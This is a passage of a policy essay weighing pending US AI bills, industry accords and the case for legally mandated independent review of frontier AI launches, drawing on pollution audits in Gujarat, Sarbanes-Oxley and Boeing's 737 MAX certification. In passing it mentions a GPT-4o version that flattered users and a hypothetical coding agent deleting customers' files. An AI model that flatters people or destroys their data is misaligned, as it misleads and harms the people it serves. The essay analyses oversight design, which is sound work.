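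### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals would go further than the current American rules. None appears to have become law by early December.

**Senator Mark Warner's bill** would create an AI Safety Board and give it access to models 45 days before release. Warner tried to get it through the Senate on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. Roll Call reported that Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked quick passage. The Senate can still pass the bill, but Warner would now need time for debate and a vote.

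With the coding agent eight weeks from release, the 45 days would require the company to hand over the model within 11 days. If it made a serious change after that, the board might not have tested the version that customers would receive. The company would therefore want to hear its staff's objections before handing over the model, which is earlier than many companies ask for them.

**The FRONTIER Act** comes from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Mowshowitz, writing before he had read the whole bill, describes it as a federal version of the laws in California and New York. Developers would publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, assess the risks of internal use and report incidents. The government could shut models down in an emergency, and the largest companies would face a licensing scheme.

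The bill would also permanently override state laws on the subject. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce it, and Mowshowitz points out that if this official had no interest in doing so, no one else could. If the final text didn't require an annual audit, the override could end the audit duty that Illinois created for companies. In Mowshowitz's reading, the bill also doesn't require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

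In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only after convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Few objections to a launch could meet that test, because most concern a possible harm rather than an imminent one. Safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because it was too imprecise.

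A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in an emergency. It would not require anyone to review a model before release. According to Mowshowitz, the maximum fine would be around $20 million a day.

All of these have poor prospects for now. When the accord came out, Duball said Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The companies are less opposed than this impasse suggests. On a visit to Congress in the summer, Sam Altman said he was open to mandatory testing before release and that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense", but he added that the details of a testing rule matter a lot.

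### Who would have had to hear an objection

If California's current law had been in force when Google launched Bard, it would have required Google to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. But the two reviewers who opposed the launch were probably worried about much smaller harms, and the law would not have required Google to pass on their recommendation or mention it.

In 2025, experienced testers at OpenAI thought the new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, but probably not unintended flattery like this model's. Even if the code covered it, the testers had not identified it as a danger, and the company would still have decided for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

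Under the accord, the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in would have had a better chance of being heard. The accord's internal team is supposed to check monitoring during training and testing, and it reports to a committee of the board. But the accord doesn't require the team to listen to other staff or the committee to meet before the next test. California's anonymous channel might have carried the same warning to directors within three months, if the employees were entitled to use it and the danger was great enough.

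The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to listen to staff who object. Signatories agree to promote a healthy "risk culture", and the code lists signs of one, including that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, that they use internal reporting channels, and that the company acts on what they report. An official at the AI Office could therefore ask a signatory how it had handled objections to a launch. The code doesn't require the company to answer each objection, or to have someone with authority read it before a release.

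So none of the rules in force would clearly have required a decision maker to hear an employee's objection before a launch. The bills would mostly add government testers or require more published reports, which might uncover the same fault but wouldn't require anyone to hear the employee's objection either.

A company can commit itself to answering internal objections by adding this sentence to its safety framework: "We will not release a model until the person responsible for the decision has answered every written objection from staff." In California, a large developer that broke this promise could be fined, and its employees could report the breach as a violation of the law. The developer could drop the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

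## Should independent review be required by law?

Most current rules let a frontier developer choose its own outside reviewer. The heads of the largest developers say they want Congress to go further. Their critics say such a law would mainly protect those companies from smaller rivals. Evidence from pollution audits, company accounts and aircraft certification supports legally requiring independent review for a handful of very large developers, provided that they don't choose or pay their own reviewers and that a regulator acts on the findings.

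### Why a company may launch when it should wait

The earlier formula recommended a delay when *pL*, the average loss that a delay prevents, is greater than *C*, the cost of the delay. That assumed the company counts everyone's losses. If it bears only a share *s* of the loss and considers only its own money, it delays when

*psL* > *C*

Suppose a two-week delay to the coding agent would cost $2 million and a harmful launch would do $40 million of damage, so that *L* is 20 times *C*. With *p* at 10%, the delay saves $4 million on average. A company that bears the whole loss (*s* = 1) therefore delays, but one that bears 30% of it saves itself only $1.2 million, less than the delay costs, so it launches. Customers and the company together are then $2 million worse off on average than if it had delayed, even though the company calculated correctly. In this example, the company delays only if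 it bears more than half of the loss.

Several things keep *s* low. Contracts often limit what customers can claim, and strangers may never learn whose model harmed them. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, *s* could not exceed 0.1 even if every victim won in court. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules set in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when those who cause harm couldn't pay for all of it or might never face a claim. He also argued that lawsuits have an advantage when companies know more about the danger than regulators do, which is true of frontier developers.

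Competition raises *C*. Suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million is business the company would lose to a rival. If the law made the rival wait too, the delay would cost the company only $0.5 million, and even a company that bears 30% of the loss would choose to wait. Executives who ask for a law that binds everyone may be sincere, because waiting would cost their companies less under such a law. Their customers would still go without the product for two weeks, and lawmakers should count that loss.

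A company can also withdraw from a voluntary review when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and it held a veto over several of METR's reviews. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can punish banks that ignore them, but METR has no such backing.

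### Who wants a law

Dario Amodei is the most prominent executive to ask for a legal mandate. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier generally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei would also let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model, and he argued that only a legal duty would bind every company.

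The same essay contains a good argument for leaving review voluntary. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, good practices can spread without a law. But Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and no rival had to do the same.

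Other executives spoke up within days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI's abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before exceeding each limit. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of these statements commits a company to support a particular bill, and companies often support regulation in general but then oppose the details.

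### The case against

**There is no agreed standard for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough.** Accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equivalent, so a law passed now might fix today's tests in place. Brundage and colleagues support auditing, but they warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, which would be hard to fit into a law that requires one report a year.

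**There are too few reviewers.** The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework built on mandatory tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff. If several launches came at once, some models could be released before CAISI had finished testing them.

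**Small companies would pay a larger share of their revenue.** David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models can't. A hypothetical $5 million review would cost 0.025% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 25% for one earning $20 million.

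Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small companies. In October, Sacks himself conceded that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill might be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the draft's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His objection is reasonable because computing keeps getting cheaper, but a revenue threshold like California's $500 million would exempt most start-ups. A revenue threshold would also miss some dangerous products. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

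**The largest companies may write the rules.** In an earlier exchange covered by Fortune (2026), Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's proposals for the opposite reason to Sacks. Karpf wants regulation, but not from an industry whose leaders stand to make a fortune by moving fast.

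A reader can check a bill for regulatory capture by looking at its terms, without deciding whether its supporters are sincere. A law that exempts small companies and has someone other than the developer choose the reviewer would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect itself. The largest developers would benefit much more from a law that applies to companies of every size, lets them choose their own reviewers and shields those that comply from lawsuits.

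Auditors have an interest too. *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026) criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out its assessments or what independence requires. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Those rules might keep out bad auditors, but they would also favour firms that already have accreditation over a nonprofit like METR. Brundage's co-authors also include people from UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which has begun to offer a joint AI certification with the American accountants' professional body. People with such interests can still be right about conflicts of interest, which the evidence from Gujarat below shows to be serious.

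### Lawsuits as an alternative

Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks would rather hold AI companies accountable through product liability than require them to get approval. In September he told CBS that developers are responsible for making their products safe and that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

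In the formula, stronger liability raises *s*. Liability doesn't require a regulator to understand the model, and it covers harms nobody predicted. Europe will test this approach from 9 December 2026, when its new strict product liability rules, which cover software, begin to apply. But only individuals can claim under those rules, and lost data used for work is excluded, so business customers whose files the coding agent deleted would have to rely on their contracts.

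Fines could make up for a low *s*. In the example, a company that bears 30% of the loss would delay if a harmful launch also brought a fine of more than $8 million. If the authorities caught only one harmful launch in four, the fine would have to exceed $32 million. California's maximum fine for violating SB 53 is $1 million.

Lawsuits and fines don't work when the damage from a disaster exceeds the company's assets, because the company can't pay for it. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and he doesn't think complying with the regulation should be enough to protect a company from lawsuits. Although he is often critical of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

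### What a court can demand

A written objection can become evidence in a lawsuit. If a company's coding agent deletes customers' files, the customers' lawyers will want any memo in which an engineer predicted it. Staff who know this may write "consider further mitigations" instead of "this will destroy people's data".

The best-known American example concerns a data breach that the bank Capital One announced in July 2019. The security firm Mandiant investigated it and issued a report that September. Customers sued and asked for the report, but Capital One refused, citing the work-product doctrine, which protects documents a party prepares because of a lawsuit. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand the report over, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order.

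Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains that Capital One had to show it would not have had the report prepared in substantially the same form without the lawsuits. Several facts counted against it. Mandiant was already under contract to the bank before the breach, and the bank reclassified Mandiant's fees as legal expenses only in December 2019. The report had also gone to the board, about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm (Willkie, 2020). On appeal, Capital One argued that its outside lawyers had changed the purpose and scope of Mandiant's work, and it pointed to its own separate internal investigation. The district judge rejected both arguments (Privacy World, 2020).

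A mandate would probably make this problem worse. If the law required a review whether or not anyone sued, a company would struggle to argue that it wrote the review because of a lawsuit. This is one court's decision, and other courts have been more protective. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran an ordinary investigation alongside one that its lawyers directed, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material. A company could copy that arrangement, but the people deciding whether to launch need the frank version, which a court is more likely to demand.

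Lawmakers can solve this by protecting the documents. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 shields most reports that hospitals prepare for registered patient-safety organisations, but leaves patients' medical records available to courts. An AI law could similarly protect the text of an internal objection but not the test results or logs. This would make it harder for people harmed by a product to prove that the company knew of the danger. One compromise would protect an objection only if the decision maker had answered it in writing before the launch, which would give companies a reason to reply.

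Nobody seems to have measured how much the fear of lawsuits affects what AI staff write. That fear is a good reason to draft a mandate carefully, but it does little to justify rejecting one, because courts can already demand the records of voluntary reviews.

### Gujarat's compulsory audits

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat made yearly pollution audits compulsory for factories likely to pollute heavily. A factory that didn't submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

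Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a change to this system over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
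- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The other factories stayed under the old rules, where an audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average. That was less than a full set of measurements would cost, so some auditors had probably not taken any. Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at factories in both groups. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, this is how many readings fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

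| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for this pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest factories improving most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction in pollution as 28%. The state adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

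Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

The experiment shows that a mandate can produce mostly worthless paperwork for years, and that a different arrangement can make auditors much more honest. It doesn't show whether audits should be compulsory, because they were compulsory for both groups. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved alone. They think the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings.

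Even the severe penalties didn't produce full compliance. In each year, about 30% of the factories in the study submitted no audit, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. But the regulator did punish polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits. Honest reports might have had much less effect without that threat.

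The White House accord currently has the same weakness as Gujarat's old rules, because each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic has proposed something closer to Gujarat's new rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says frontier developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developers' risk reports. The Decoder reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

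Repeating an auditor's work would be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, which anyone with the right instrument can measure again, because two experts can read the same evidence about a model's goals and honestly disagree. Repeat checks would work best on countable results, such as how many staged incidents a company's monitoring catches. A second team could rerun one test in five without warning.

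### Financial controls after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows more directly what a mandate costs and achieves. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of listed American companies to assess their companies' financial controls every year, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. A typical control prevents employees from approving payments they requested themselves.

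Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rules began to apply. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the rules probably caused the differences between them. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but they paid much higher audit fees, and compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. This supports Sacks's argument about fixed costs.

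Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017) that small companies exempt from the outside opinion saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But they also estimated that these companies lost $719 million in earnings because they left weaknesses unrepaired, and that investors were late to learn of problems that reduced share values by $935 million. These estimates rely on more assumptions than Iliev's comparison, but they suggest that an exemption can cost more than it saves, even for the companies that receive it.

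Evidence also supports the worry about box-ticking. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness at the time, and that share fell over the years as companies learned to complete the assessment without finding the problem.

The act created a body to inspect and punish auditors, and limited the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported the idea. Companies still hire and pay the firms that audit them.

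The main difference between auditing accounts and reviewing AI is how soon mistakes come to light. False accounts are usually discovered within a few years, so researchers could compare what auditors said with what was true. If the reviewers of an AI system wrongly conclude that a catastrophe is very unlikely, there may be no sign of their mistake until the catastrophe happens.

### Boeing's reviewers

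Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the aircraft, but the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The FAA had once appointed such employees itself, and they reported directly to it, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing selected and supervised them.

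The House transport committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the FAA did not learn of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

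Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel reported to the FAA in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. An AI regulator would have the same reason to delegate, and might accept a company's own safety team as the required reviewer. If it does, the law should bar the project's managers from setting the reviewers' pay and require the reviewers to report serious test results directly to the regulator. The MAX was a failure of one kind of mandate rather than of certification in general. Commercial flying has become very safe under compulsory review, though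 better engineering and training also contributed.

### What a law can and can't require

A law can require actions that an inspector is able to check. Companies can carry out most of them without holding a real review:

| Requirement | What an inspector could check | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer | Who chose and paid the reviewer | Hire someone lenient |
| Access | Which requests the company refused, and why | Hand over thousands of irrelevant files |
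| A written reply to each objection | Whether the reply came before the launch | Write "we have considered this" |
| Publication | The public report against the full one | Agree on vague wording |
| A waiting period | The dates | Leave the model untested while the time passes |

Having someone other than the company assign the reviewer would help with most of these problems, because an independent reviewer can complain about irrelevant files or empty replies. Independent review would also reduce the need for a settled safety standard, because the law could instead require the company to state its own safety claim, let a qualified outsider challenge it, and publish the answer.

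A law can make the company ask each member of the project team privately whether they would launch, and can punish retaliation. Whether they answer honestly will still depend on how the company treated the last person who objected, because no law can make people disagree sincerely. If a law demanded one written objection per launch, companies would appoint someone to write it, and the experiments on role-played dissent suggest that colleagues would easily dismiss the result.

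Waiting periods need the most care because they add costs to harmless launches too. If a law made all 1,000 launches in the earlier example wait two weeks, at a cost of $2 million each, the total cost would be $2 billion. Even if the companies used the time to find and fix every fault, they would prevent only $800 million of damage, from 20 harmful launches at $40 million each. If only the 110 launches that experts object to had to wait, the cost would be $220 million and the companies could prevent up to $480 million of damage.

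At that 2% rate of harmful launches, requiring a wait before every launch is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 50 times *C*. That may well be true of the few models that could help cause a catastrophe, but it is very unlikely for a routine chatbot update. Requiring a wait only when someone objects would delay fewer launches, but it would give managers a new reason to discourage objections. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting outside reviewers trigger the wait too.

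Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to build its successor. The wait would add time to review a decision that companies tend to treat less carefully than a launch.

### Designs between a mandate and a promise

Lawmakers could offer companies **protection from lawsuits** in return for holding a review. The original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Such protection would encourage companies to hold a review but give them less reason to act on it. If it lowered *s* from 0.3 to 0.1, a delay would save the company in the example $0.4 million instead of $1.2 million. The protection makes more sense if a company loses it by ignoring a serious finding. Brundage and colleagues propose instead protecting researchers and auditors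 who test models in good faith and follow established practice. That would give reviewers one less reason to be timid without lowering the developer's *s*.

**Licensed private auditors** would give a regulator some control over quality without making it do every review. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to audit the auditors. It would resemble the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created for accountants, with the government approving its standards. Licensing alone would repeat Gujarat's mistake, since the auditors there were certified too. The supervising body should also assign the auditors and pay them from a levy. A 0.1% levy on a company's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year, enough for a large permanent team.

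Private auditors may not be worth setting up yet. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that private auditing would have to be built from scratch, whereas a government team might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. The government would need to pay enough to hire people those companies also want. Government reviewers can also come under political pressure, so they should have to publish their findings on the same terms as private ones.

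**Disclosure** is the cheapest option. California already makes large developers say how far outsiders took part in their assessments. A stronger rule would make every launch report state who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer asked for and didn't get, and whether the company changed anything as a result. If there was no review, the report would have to say so in its first paragraph. Insurers could charge more to cover a model without independent review, and government buyers could refuse it. Brundage and colleagues recommend using insurance and public purchasing this way. But disclosure protects only people who can act on the information, which doesn't include strangers harmed by a cyberattack, since they never chose the model.

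Whichever design lawmakers choose, they have to decide what happens when a review isn't finished by the launch date. If the company may launch anyway, it has a reason to answer the reviewers slowly. If it must wait however long the review takes, an understaffed agency could delay a harmless product for months. A sensible default would let the company release the model to a limited group of customers while the review continues, and pause the review deadline whenever the company is late with what the reviewers requested.
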